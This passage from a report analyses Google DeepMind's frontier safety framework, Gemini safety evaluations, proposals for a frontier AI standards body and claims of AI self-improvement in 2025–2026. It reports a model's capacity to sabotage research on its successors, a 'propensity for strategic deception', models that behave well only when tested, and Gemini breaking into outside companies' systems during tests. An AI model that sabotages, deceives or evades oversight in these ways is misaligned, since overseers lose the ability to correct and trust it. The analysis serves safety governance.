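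When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google's staff, with outside experts "as needed", judge how close it is to the real threshold and write a response plan. Most plans rely on security measures to stop people from stealing or altering the model's weights, and deployment measures to limit what the model can do in use. For a model that does research, the deployment measures Google suggests are restricting its access, monitoring it, auditing it and training it to behave well. Once a model reaches one of the two levels, Google also has to write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

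Since February 2025 Google has taken its security levels from RAND, an American research organisation. For a model that speeds up AI research, it recommends level 3, which may include controls that stop anyone from accessing the weights on their own. For a model that automates a team's work, it recommends level 4, which may add isolating the weights and strengthening the data centres that hold them. Google reasons that anyone with such a model and enough chips could soon build something much more powerful, which "could be catastrophic" if nobody had a defence against it. It accepts that level 4 might slow innovation considerably, which is partly why it recommends only level 3 for models that speed up research.

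Google may go ahead without following its own recommendation if it judges the existing security adequate, for instance because it matches what other developers give similar models. If no competitor had reached level 4, Google could also stay below it and still comply with the framework.

### Whether Google would have to stop

In May 2024 Google DeepMind came closest to promising a halt. If a model reached the warning level in tests before the right protections were ready, the company would either put further deployment or development on hold or "implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. This was meant to keep any model from reaching a threshold without the right security, or from going into use there without the right safeguards. In February 2025 Google DeepMind said only that its response plan might involve pausing, and in September it removed the sentence about a hold.

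Under the current rules, Google may release a model that has reached one of the research levels, or put it to "high-risk" use inside the company, only after an internal review finds the remaining risk acceptable. The glossary gives automating machine-learning research as an example of high-risk use. In September 2025 the internal condition covered only large-scale use, so it might have missed a small group running a closed loop, which the April 2026 wording would cover. Google DeepMind also made the list of conditions firmer by dropping the words "for example" that had introduced it in September. These changes strengthen the part of the framework that bears most directly on self-improvement.

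While the review goes on, Google can keep training the model, because it exempts "further development" from the conditions on deployment. Only the security condition still applies, and Google can meet that by finding its own security adequate. The exemption may let engineers fix a problem through further training, but it also allows the model to become more capable while the problem remains unsolved.

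The reviewers are Google's own people. In February 2025 Google DeepMind named three internal councils that might approve response plans, including its AGI Safety Council. The April 2026 version refers only to "the appropriate governance function". A member of the AI governance institute GovAI assessed that version in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), calling it a clear improvement overall but objecting that Google does not disclose who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Ibrahim had left much the same question open in her 2023 interview with Time.

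Google can rewrite the framework when it likes and has done so three times in two years, but the framework is no longer purely voluntary. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act now impose duties on developers of the most advanced models, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate documents to meet these duties, while Google seems to be relying on the framework itself, as the GovAI reviewer noted. Google may therefore be legally required to follow its own framework, though the framework leaves most of the judgements to Google.

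### Protections that depend on other companies

Google DeepMind warns on the first page of the framework's current version that adopting certain protections would make society safer "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This idea was in the framework by February 2025, when Google described its recommended security levels as "of limited social utility" unless the entire field applied them. The framework recommends security level 4 on the same condition. When Hassabis made a pause conditional on everyone joining in January 2026, that condition had been in the company's written rules for almost a year.

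The argument is largely right about theft. If five companies have models that can automate research and one guards its weights badly, a thief will go to that one, and the other four companies' heavy spending on security won't keep the capability out of the thief's hands. That spending would still protect their own models, and theft is harder when only one company is vulnerable than when all five are, but the benefit to everyone else is smaller than the cost might suggest.

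The argument that safeguards depend on other companies adopting them too is much weaker when the danger is losing control of a model. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that dealing with AI systems that purposefully undermine human control also required safeguards on every system with critical capabilities. That is true of the risk to the whole world, but if a Google model secretly planted a fault in its successor, Google's monitoring could catch it whether or not OpenAI monitored anything. Google therefore has good reason to adopt this kind of protection even if other companies don't, and the clause about them is no excuse for delay.

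### How Google tested Gemini 3 Pro

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) came out the same month. To test the model's ability to do AI research, the company used RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks that take an engineer several hours each, but left out two that required internet access. The remaining five included speeding up a program that trains a language model and using small experiments to work out how best to set up a larger model, both of which would matter in a self-improvement loop.

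Google gave the model 32 hours per task, split into 16 two-hour attempts, and compared its scores with that of a human-written solution. To estimate the model's best score from 16 attempts, Google ran 24 attempts, drew many random samples of 16 and recorded the highest score in each. On the task about scaling up from small experiments, the model had no access to its scores and couldn't select its best attempt, so Google used the average score.

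Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as the earlier Gemini 2.5 models on three of the tasks and scored roughly twice as high on the two described above. Its overall result was still "substantially below the alert threshold", and Google concluded that the model had reached neither level.

Low RE-Bench scores are good evidence about automation, because a model that falls well short on tasks lasting a few hours is not about to replace a research team. They are less direct evidence about acceleration. Google reasoned that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what researchers do, so a model that scores low on it is unlikely to speed up the whole. But a tool can make a team faster without being able to finish any of its projects alone, as AlphaEvolve had already shown on a small scale. Since the acceleration threshold is about whether AI progress has in fact sped up, the best test is the laboratory's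 own pace, which Google had allowed itself in September to use as evidence. Google DeepMind's later *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) did assess AI research as a whole, and found no significant end-to-end acceleration, though AI was automating some parts of the work.

Outside testers examined whether Gemini 3 Pro could sabotage research on its successors. They found it better at this than earlier Gemini models, but not consistently successful at complicated sabotage with many steps. They thought it unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own through such sabotage, but also found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google DeepMind replied that severe harm was very unlikely because the model wasn't good enough at hiding its actions or understanding its own situation. In Google's own tests, the model had passed one of four stealth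 challenges and three of eleven on situational awareness. That is a fair reason to release this model, but it depends on the model's limited abilities and will not apply to a more capable one that is equally prone to deception.

No model had yet set off the alert for AI research, but a cybersecurity alert gives an idea of how Google responds. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, which put it over the alert threshold. Google also tested it on 13 new, more realistic challenges, each simulating an attack from start to finish. The model completed none, so Google decided that it had not reached the critical level, kept its precautions in place and released it.

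The results for chemical and biological weapons are harder to interpret. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the alert threshold, and for a time Google could not rule out that it had reached the critical level too. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, but Google had revised the framework in between and considered the new version "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". The new calibration may well be better, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it is better or just looser when the same company writes the thresholds, runs the tests and revises both.

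### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had been slower to publish its results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It opened the model to the public on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental, but published no safety documentation until mid-April, when it released a short summary of the model's abilities, limits and test results, known as a model card. Critics argued that this broke promises Google had made to governments. In 2023 it had agreed with the White House to publish reports on significant new models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024 it had signed international commitments to assess its models' risks before deploying them and to be open about how it did so.

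At the end of August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians took up the complaint in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, as Time reported. They wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, and to commit to a timetable for publishing safety evaluations.

Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that its models went through rigorous safety checks, some by outside testers. In the spring it had defended the missing model card by saying that the release was experimental. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, set out a similar policy for the fuller technical report, which Google would publish once per model family, after the 2.5 series became generally available. The technical report was out by 1 August, when Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) referred readers to it.

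The disagreement was largely about what counts as a release. Google had some reason to wait, since an early version may change and make a report on it out of date. But the public was already using the model, and calling it experimental did not change what people could do with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the first model to reach the alert threshold for cyberattacks, so outsiders had good reason to want the results early.

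The framework in force at the time matched Google's position. If a model had reached a critical level, Google DeepMind required an approved safety case only before "general availability deployment", so an experimental release could come earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached a critical level, so the rule would not have delayed it in any case. On 22 September, less than a month after the letter, Google extended the requirement to external deployments in general, close to the definition the parliamentarians had asked for. Google did not give them a timetable, and the April 2026 version of the framework still contains no deadline for publishing test results.

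## May to July 2026: a proposal for a US-led testing body

Google's framework applies only to Google. In the spring and summer of 2026, Hassabis argued for rules that would also cover its competitors, and he began by trying to alarm people. Closing Google's developer conference in May, he said people would one day look back and realise they had been standing "in the foothills of the singularity".

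Hassabis meant "singularity" in a milder sense than the usual one, a point at which self-improving machines advance technology so fast that nobody can foresee what comes next. At Stanford that same week, he told the university's president, Jonathan Levin, that he meant the era around the arrival of AGI, which he expected in 2030, give or take a year. McDowell (2026) published the transcript in June. In an interview for Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis admitted that his wording was "a little bit provocative". He wanted governments, economists and the public to prepare more urgently.

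He told Axios that "all the leading labs are quite focused on" self-improvement. He said it would clearly speed up research but also carried risks, which he did not list. So far, he saw "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers much more productive.

The soft kind is less alarming because it speeds up only part of the work. Even if agents wrote code instantly, people would still have to choose the experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results.

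The phrase was quickly becoming outdated, though. By September, AI was doing most of the work on the great majority of the laboratory's code changes. People were still guiding most of those changes, so Hassabis was right that people were in charge.

Hassabis told Axios that the next year of AI agents would be "a little bit like a practice run" for AGI. Anthropic's Mythos model had caught businesses and governments unprepared with its ability to find and exploit security flaws, and he called it a "good warning shot across the bow". In December he had hoped that any such warning would be just serious enough to make countries agree on basic standards. He was already discussing safety measures with the heads of other laboratories, but would not tell Axios which ones.

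### The race to the bottom

At Stanford, Levin pointed out that the laboratories were in breakneck competition and asked whether Hassabis still thought they should regulate themselves. Hassabis said the technology had gone at least as well as he had imagined 20 years earlier, but the conditions around it had not. Ideally, he said, he would have built AGI in a research facility, perhaps like CERN, where the best people could criticise one another's ideas and understand each step they took. AGI would have arrived "maybe 10 years later", but he said people could have benefited in the meantime because researchers could have used parts of the work to make specialised systems like AlphaFold.

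The claim about benefits is doubtful. By his own account, AlphaFold had a clear measure of success and about 150,000 protein structures to learn from, which had taken 50 years of laboratory work to produce. Few problems in medicine have both that much data and such a clear measure. He also told Levin that there ought to be 20 AlphaFolds and that there were not enough, though the industry had by then spent enormous sums on AI. Ten more years of careful work might still justify a slower supply of cures, but he made the delay sound almost harmless.

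He said chatbots ended any chance of doing it that way. He had not expected a program to learn language so well from the internet without acting in the world. Once programs could do this, AI became a product that companies could improve with engineering and money. The companies were now in a contest that was "pretty life or death for them", and the United States and China were rivals too.

He called this a prisoners' dilemma. Suppose two companies each decide whether to spend an extra month on safety tests. If both do, each gains 3 points, and if neither does, each gains 1. If only one does, it gets nothing and its rival gets 4. Each company gets more points by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does, so both skip them and end up with 1 point instead of 3. This is the "race to the bottom" that Hassabis wanted to stop. If a rule kept untested models off the market, a company that skipped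 the tests would get nothing, and testing would become the better choice.

Hassabis accepted that governments would have to be involved, but he thought ordinary regulation was too slow. He said a rule from two years earlier would be "ancient history", and that the leading scientists would not even agree on a short list of checks. He wanted something "fleet-footed" that the leading laboratories helped inform, because they could see what was happening. He said he would probably talk about his ideas later in the year.

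### June: the US government acts first

Amodei published a plan of his own on 10 June. He wrote that Washington's first steps on AI were "at least a year out of step" with its progress. He wanted the government to have the legal power to block dangerous models, and mandatory tests that went further than an executive order Trump had already issued, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Qualified outsiders would carry out the tests. He modelled the plan on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

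Two days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department required Amodei's company, Anthropic, to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI, hoping to avoid similar restrictions, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 at first only to partners the government had vetted, and released it to the public in early July.

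In *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, an Axios interview published with his essay on 14 July, Hassabis calls the restrictions "a bit of a wake-up call". He had already spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of rival laboratories, so the restrictions can't have given him the idea. But they did give the companies a selfish reason to like it, since a company that has just watched a competitor lose its best models overnight might well prefer a review with known rules and a known length.

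### What Hassabis proposed

In the essay, Hassabis asked the United States to set up a standards body for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, Wall Street's industry-funded regulator. Like FINRA, it would answer to the federal government. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. He told Axios that most members should be independent, including some winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The industry would provide most of the funding, because the body would need a lot of computing power and would have to compete with the laboratories for staff.

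The body would choose a set of benchmarks. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", and its maker as a "Frontier Lab". Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. Hassabis hoped companies would want the label, calling it "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset". California's SB 53 instead defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. If AI keeps finding more efficient ways to train AI, a very capable model might need much less computing power, so benchmarks seem the better choice. The weakness of benchmarks is that only a model's maker can run them before release.

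The body would encourage Frontier Labs to follow good practices, such as publishing model cards, keeping their systems secure, vetting key staff and funding enough safety research. Google had published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the public began using the model, so following even this mild clause would have meant a change for the company.

At first the laboratories would share models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". Read literally, that is a maximum, so a company that handed over its model the night before launch would still be taking part. Even the full 30 days is about half the time Google set aside for further safety tests on Gemini Ultra in the winter of 2023. Sharing might delay a company little, though, if the review ran alongside its own launch preparations. That would weaken the prisoners' dilemma, unless a test found a problem that took months to fix.

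Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", passing them could become a condition of selling a frontier model in the United States. This requirement would change the companies' incentives most. Hassabis did not say who would decide that the tests were good enough, or by when. The rule could apply to models from any country, including open ones that anybody can download. But a Chinese company could still publish an open model elsewhere, and copies would spread regardless of American rules. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, open models beyond any government's control could have today's hacking abilities and far more dangerous biological and nuclear ones.

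The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and "other high-risk domains". For AI agents, they could also look for attempts to get round safety guardrails and for signs of deception. Hassabis wanted the body to check that models write out their reasoning in a form people can read, and that laboratories put digital watermarks on AI-generated images. Readable reasoning matters much more than watermarks for self-improvement, since it may show why a model made a change to its successor. Deception is harder to test for, because a model that is good at deceiving people may behave well whenever it detects signs that it is being tested.

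The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and drop any that had become too easy. This was his answer to the problem he had described at Stanford. If scientists couldn't agree on a list of checks, the government could at least create an organisation that kept changing the list. The laboratories would help write the first tests. Later the body would need its own secret tests, because a company that knows the questions can train its model to answer them without making it any safer.

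If the situation became serious enough, the plan could also include "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". In January Hassabis had supported a pause if every company joined, but had not suggested who would organise it. The new body could organise one, at least among companies that wanted to sell in the United States. Hassabis did not explain what they would have to stop doing, for how long, or what would happen to a company that refused.

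### From building together to testing separately

The essay does not mention CERN, though two months earlier Hassabis had said at Stanford that he would have chosen a laboratory like it. In his earlier plan, the leading developers would have taken the last steps to AGI together. Under the new proposal, they would work separately and the standards body would examine each company's finished model.

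The new plan requires far less of Google, which would keep its models and its chance of reaching AGI first. It is also much easier to start, because one country could set up the body. Hassabis wanted it running within months, ideally "before year-end", whereas he had never said when a joint project would begin. He still hoped the body would lead to shared international standards.

But the joint project was meant to end the race, while the standards body would only set a minimum for the products of that race. Once the tests were compulsory, a company would gain nothing by skipping them, but it would still gain by building its model sooner. With self-improving AI, the time spent building a model may be more dangerous than its release.

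### What a check before release would miss

Hassabis addressed self-improvement in one sentence, writing that "on the horizon" people would need "robust safeguards to maintain control of increasingly agentic, recursively self-improving systems" and would also have to deal with unknown problems that would become clear only over time. His list of tests does not mention self-improving systems, although he had said in May that all the leading laboratories were focused on building them.

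Suppose a laboratory finishes training a model in January, gives it to the standards body at the beginning of June and plans to release it in July. By June, the model may have spent five months writing code for its successor, running experiments on it and grading its training data. If the model has a hidden fault, the successor may have inherited it before any outsider could examine the model. Even if the testers blocked the model's release, the laboratory could still train the successor.

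A faster loop would make this worse. If a new generation took only three weeks, a laboratory would replace a model before its 30-day review ended. A laboratory might also decide that its best model was worth more for doing research than as a product and never release it, in which case the standards body would have no reason to see it.

The slowdown clause could cover these cases because it refers to development, not release. But the body could have no way of knowing that a closed loop had started and a slowdown was needed. Under the plan, it learns about models when companies share them before launch. Hassabis did not ask companies to report how much of their research AI was doing, how quickly it was speeding up, or what their unreleased models were working on.

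Google's framework already goes further than this. It requires an internal review before Google uses a model that has reached one of the research levels to automate AI research in-house. Hassabis could have proposed that the standards body see these reviews and that other laboratories conduct them too. That would have been a modest request, since Google had already promised to do the reviews.

Amodei's plan is better on this point because it includes tests for automated research and loss of control. But his comparison with aircraft has a similar weakness. An airliner does nothing until somebody flies it, whereas an unreleased AI model can already be helping to build the next one. One FAA rule might help. A manufacturer needs an experimental certificate before it can test-fly a prototype. The AI equivalent would be a permit that a laboratory needed before using a new model for AI research.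 Companies would dislike this far more than a check before launch, because it would slow the work they hope will put them ahead.

### Support and objections

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk all praised the essay, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the framework "excellent" and wrote that everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems. The three leading laboratories' plans all called for outside tests before release, American leadership and rules that applied only to the most powerful models.

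Amodei, Hassabis and Altman disagreed about who should have the final say. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release from its first day. Hassabis preferred an industry-funded body that would start with voluntary reviews. In the Financial Times, Altman had proposed an American-led forum like the IAEA that would certify countries as well as companies, and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply. Hassabis's body would be the quickest to set up, since companies can begin sharing models without a new law. Amodei's agency would deal with the race sooner, because a company could not opt out.

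Industry funding for the body worried people outside the companies. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, three specialists, two of them former government AI officials, compared the proposal to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Firms that issued securities paid the agencies for ratings, which turned out to be far too generous. The comparison is only partly fair, because an issuer that disliked one agency's rating could go to another, while a laboratory would have only one standards body. That protection would weaken if the body handed much of the testing to outside auditors, as Hassabis suggested it might, and let the companies choose among them.

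FINRA can also count on its fees because brokerage firms that deal with the public have to belong to it. In the voluntary phase, an AI company that disliked its results could stop both paying and sharing. The Council's specialists proposed that companies pay for shared testing equipment, but that only money from outside the industry pay for deciding what counts as safe. This division seems sensible, because companies would do the most harm by influencing the choice of standard.

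They doubted that allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards. The public might also distrust it if it tested only for what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. They also foresaw a security problem that FINRA has never had, because a body with early access to every leading laboratory's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and some of its findings would be state secrets. Testing each model on its maker's computers would reduce the risk of theft, but the testers would then depend on the company they were examining.

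Another of their objections is directly relevant to self-improvement. A certificate describes a model on the day of the test, but some systems keep changing afterward. Quarterly updates to the tests would not help if companies changed their models every few weeks.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, opposed any regulatory agency. In August, arguing with Amodei online, he called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that he expected models to wait a long time for approval while China accepted no such limits. Hassabis's plan partly answers this objection, since it limits the length of the review and would apply to Chinese models sold in the United States. It would not slow Chinese companies at home,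 and Sacks has a point that a compulsory test could become a bottleneck if the body were short of staff.

Smaller companies had a different complaint. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already employ the lawyers and security teams that a certification process would require. In September Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He wrote that he wanted guardrails too, but that "the dispute is over who writes them", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Hassabis's proposal partly meets this criticism by exempting weaker models and offering open-source developers seats on the board, but the leading laboratories would still help to write the first tests.

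### What became of the plan

For a few days it seemed that the government might adopt the idea. By 17 July, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had helped to develop. The warning shots of the spring and summer led the administration to draft an executive order. Then Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, publicly opposed new rules, and the order stalled, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it did anything more.

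The three companies went ahead without the government. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported on their talks in mid-September, and two days later OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on an idea from Hassabis. By 24 September they had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Their list of possible leaders included former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and President Biden's former science adviser Arati Prabhakar, though some people on the list had not yet been approached.

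This body is much weaker than the one Hassabis described. FINRA's authority comes from US law and the federal agency that oversees it. A private association cannot keep a model off the US market, so companies would not be required to pass its tests, and that requirement was meant to change their incentives. Stan (2026) wrote in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the new body's enforcement powers were still undefined. Bill Gates had said a few days earlier that self-regulation was not enough for AI.

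A slowdown would also be harder to arrange. Rival companies that agree to develop products more slowly could break competition law, and a federal overseer might have been able to protect them. 李 proposes that the new body support third-party testing, write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how laboratories should keep their existing promises, and certify auditors, but does not list a slowdown among its functions.

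The companies had not settled whether the body would test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing. Some members of the working group thought the center lacked the resources for the job, but they had not agreed how to divide the work. The companies did not expect Meta or most open-source developers to be part of the first round, although those developers' models could fall under the standards later if they became capable enough. Hassabis had thought it important that the rules apply to every frontier model, open or closed, and the danger he had described to Axios came partly from open models.

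The three companies do not appear to have launched the body by early December 2026, though Hassabis had hoped it would be operating that year.

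## August to December 2026: new leadership and faster releases

On 5 August 2026, three weeks after publishing his plan for a testing body, Hassabis handed the daily management of Google DeepMind to Kavukcuoglu and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu is a senior vice president and reports to Pichai. He did not take the title of chief executive, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

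Gemini 3.5 Pro, Google's next flagship model, had missed a June launch date and was still not out. Noam Shazeer, a leader of Gemini, had left for OpenAI that summer, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, had gone to Anthropic. Alphabet's shares fell about 5% on the news of the reshuffle.

Hassabis gave staff a different reason, writing that AGI was close and that getting the next steps right was critical for humanity. He planned to spend more time at Isomorphic Labs. He also praised the "great progress" on new models and mentioned Gemini 4, which Google had not yet released. Pichai told staff that Google had the talent, computing power and distribution to compete. Products such as Search and Android let Google distribute a new model to an enormous number of people very quickly.

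Both explanations may be true. Hassabis may have wanted to think about AGI instead of launch dates, and Pichai may have wanted someone else to manage launches. Either way, Hassabis, who had asked for a slower approach to AGI, no longer runs the laboratory. Kavukcuoglu now runs it and reports to Pichai, who told staff to accelerate. It is hard to judge how much this changed in practice, because Hassabis said Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues had already been running Gemini for a while, and Google had been speeding up under Hassabis too.

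### Jeff Dean's company

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, also left the same day, after 27 years, to found Discovery Loop with three other Google veterans, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. The company aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply cloud computing.

Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns. Dean told the New York Times that working outside a public company gave the team room to make decisions that were not purely in its financial interests. DeepMind's founders had spent years negotiating for something similar until Alphabet ended the talks in 2021. Dean gained his independence by leaving, but he will still rely on Alphabet for money and chips.

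Alphabet now has a stake in two attempts to automate AI research. Google's Frontier Safety Framework covers only one of them, because it applies to Google's own models. If Discovery Loop built a system that could replace a research team, the framework would not require a safety case or an internal review. Alphabet could make similar rules a condition of its money and computing power, and it would be in a strong position to insist on them because AI companies need chips.

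### Four models in five weeks

In September Google confirmed that Gemini had entered outside companies' systems during tests, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

On 30 September Google announced Argon, the first of its new models. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, described it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that would be "rolling out soon". Google opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October, as he announced in a second post, also called *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Three more models, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, had followed by 18 November.

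Carbon is for hard problems that need long reasoning, Hydrogen handles everyday tasks quickly, and Neon falls between them, according to 羅 (2026), in *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良*. Google sells Neon mainly for complicated programming and business work, at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Kavukcuoglu said Neon had set records for daily use in the Gemini app and in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, but gave no user numbers.

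Google released four models in 36 days, or one every twelve days. Under the plan Hassabis published in July, companies would share each new model with the standards body for up to 30 days before release. At Google's autumn pace, the body would have had two or three Gemini models to examine at a time, as well as models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. It might examine them faster if they were closely related, because a fault in one would probably appear in the others. But it would need a large staff, and Sacks's worry about bottlenecks looks more reasonable at this pace than it did in the summer.

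A burst of releases is weaker evidence of fast research than it looks, because a laboratory can build one large model and then make smaller or cheaper versions of it, for instance by training a small model to imitate the large one. In December 2023 Google announced three sizes of the first Gemini on a single day, all from one generation. If Google had launched Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon together in November, the research behind them would have been the same, but people would have talked much less about a winning streak.

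Google counts a model as able to automate AI research only if it can do a team's work at roughly the same total cost as people. Suppose a coding agent running on Neon reads 20 million tokens in a day and writes one million. At the public price that costs $60 plus $15, or $75, which is much less than a day of a senior engineer's time. The team's experiments also use expensive chips, but they would use them whether people or the agent were in charge. So the cost of the model is probably not what keeps Google below that threshold, and the question is how much of the job an agent can do without help.

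Alphabet planned to spend almost $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026. On one day in October, investors worried about the spending took about half a trillion dollars off the company's market value, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). Kavukcuoglu therefore had good reason that autumn to talk about what the money was buying.

### What the Argon safety report found

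Google DeepMind published a safety report on Argon, dated October. This was an improvement on 2025, when the public used Gemini 2.5 Pro for months before the full technical report came out.

Google treated AI research as a misuse risk in 2024, but the Argon report covers it in the chapter on loss of control. Google's overall assessment of AI research takes up about five of the report's 217 pages. It found that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", where "end-to-end" means the whole process from an idea to a finished model. It also found that "some components of AI R&D are getting automated, but humans remain involved".

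Together, these findings indicate that Google had reached neither of its critical capability levels for AI research, one for speeding it up and one for automating it.

The figures on code come from the same report, and press summaries have muddled them. The News International gave the share of code changes with "nearly 75% AI involvement", which can't be quite right because it would exclude changes written entirely by AI. The 75% is presumably a minimum. Faisal more sensibly describes the figure as the share of changes with heavy AI input, which had reached 91% by September. About 88% of changes still needed people to step in repeatedly, so roughly one in eight went through with less help than that.

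If those unassisted changes were mostly small repairs, the 91% figure overstates how close Google was to a closed loop. If some of them changed how Gemini is trained, the figure understates it, because a few changes of that kind can matter more than thousands of others.

The share of code that AI writes is also a poor guide to speed. Suppose a team used to write 100 lines a day and AI now writes 75% of its code. The people may still write 100 lines while AI adds 300, so the team produces four times as much. Or the team may still produce 100 lines, with people writing only 25, and spend the saved time on something else or waste it. Extra code isn't necessarily useful either, because a laboratory may already have more ideas ready to test than chips to test them on.

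Google's figures are therefore consistent with its finding that research had not accelerated much overall. Consider a hypothetical project that takes twelve months, four of them spent writing code. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the coding takes less than two weeks and the whole project takes 8.4 months. The project runs 1.4 times as fast as before, although AI now does nearly all the coding. In February 2025 Google gave a doubling of the pace as an example of what would reach its threshold, and this project would fall well short.

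Google decides whether 1.4 times counts as "significant", since it took the numbers out of its threshold in September 2025. It also has an interest in the answer, because it would have to write a safety case if it found that a model had reached the level. I don't think the finding is wrong, because it fits with other evidence of how much people were still doing. But outsiders can't check it without knowing how Google measured its pace and what it compared that pace with.

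### The interview of 29 November

In an interview the Financial Times published on 29 November, Kavukcuoglu attributed Gemini's recent gains in ability and the faster releases to recursive self-improvement. Less than two months earlier, when he was already in charge, the laboratory had reported no significant overall acceleration.

It is difficult to know exactly how much he claimed. Faisal points out that the words "recursive self-improvement" were the newspaper's summary, not a direct quotation. Later accounts vary in strength. 羅 wrote only that Gemini's progress was connected with advances in self-improvement, The News International called self-improvement a major factor, and Faisal's headline said it drove the whole run of releases. Some online posts went much further and said that Google had "cracked" self-improving AI. A fact-check compared eight such claims with the text of the interview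 and found support for only three.

Google published no measurement of how much self-improvement had contributed. It could, for example, have given similar research projects to teams with and without AI agents and compared how long they took, or counted how many of the methods used to train Argon an agent had found. The only published measurement of AI's effect on Gemini's training is still the 1% of training time that AlphaEvolve saved in 2025. The effect is surely larger now, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

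The interview and the safety report could both be right, for several reasons. Agents may have improved between September, when the figures on code end, and late November. Kavukcuoglu may also have been referring mainly to the work after the main training run, such as fixing faults, adapting a model for different uses and preparing it for customers, where code matters more and waiting for chips matters less. Or he may have meant a gain like that of the invented project above, which finished three and a half months early. The head of a laboratory could reasonably call that a major reason for a faster schedule, even though it would not be an explosion.

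The last of these seems most likely to me, and it leaves both statements true. But each statement also suited its audience. A company will call the acceleration slight when it wants to persuade regulators that it is below a danger threshold, and important when it wants to persuade investors that its spending is paying off. If Google had published a measurement, it would have had to settle on one description.

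### How far the loop had closed

Kavukcuoglu was more specific on Google DeepMind's podcast on 19 November. He said that AI agents already controlled part of the computing power set aside for developing the next generations of Gemini and used it to run experiments, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026). He also said that people still decided the direction of the work, and that the laboratory was still far from a complete loop, in which a system could develop one generation after another without people.

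This places Google at the stage of directed agents, and probably further into it than the figures on code suggest. An agent that writes a requested program does an engineer's job, but an agent with its own supply of chips has some say over which ideas get tested, which is part of a researcher's job. Much depends on what "control" means. If people choose the experiments and the agent only launches them and collects the results, not much has changed since the spring, when Hassabis spoke of soft self-improvement. If the agent picks the experiments itself, a small loop may already be running inside the larger one, with people supervising it from outside.

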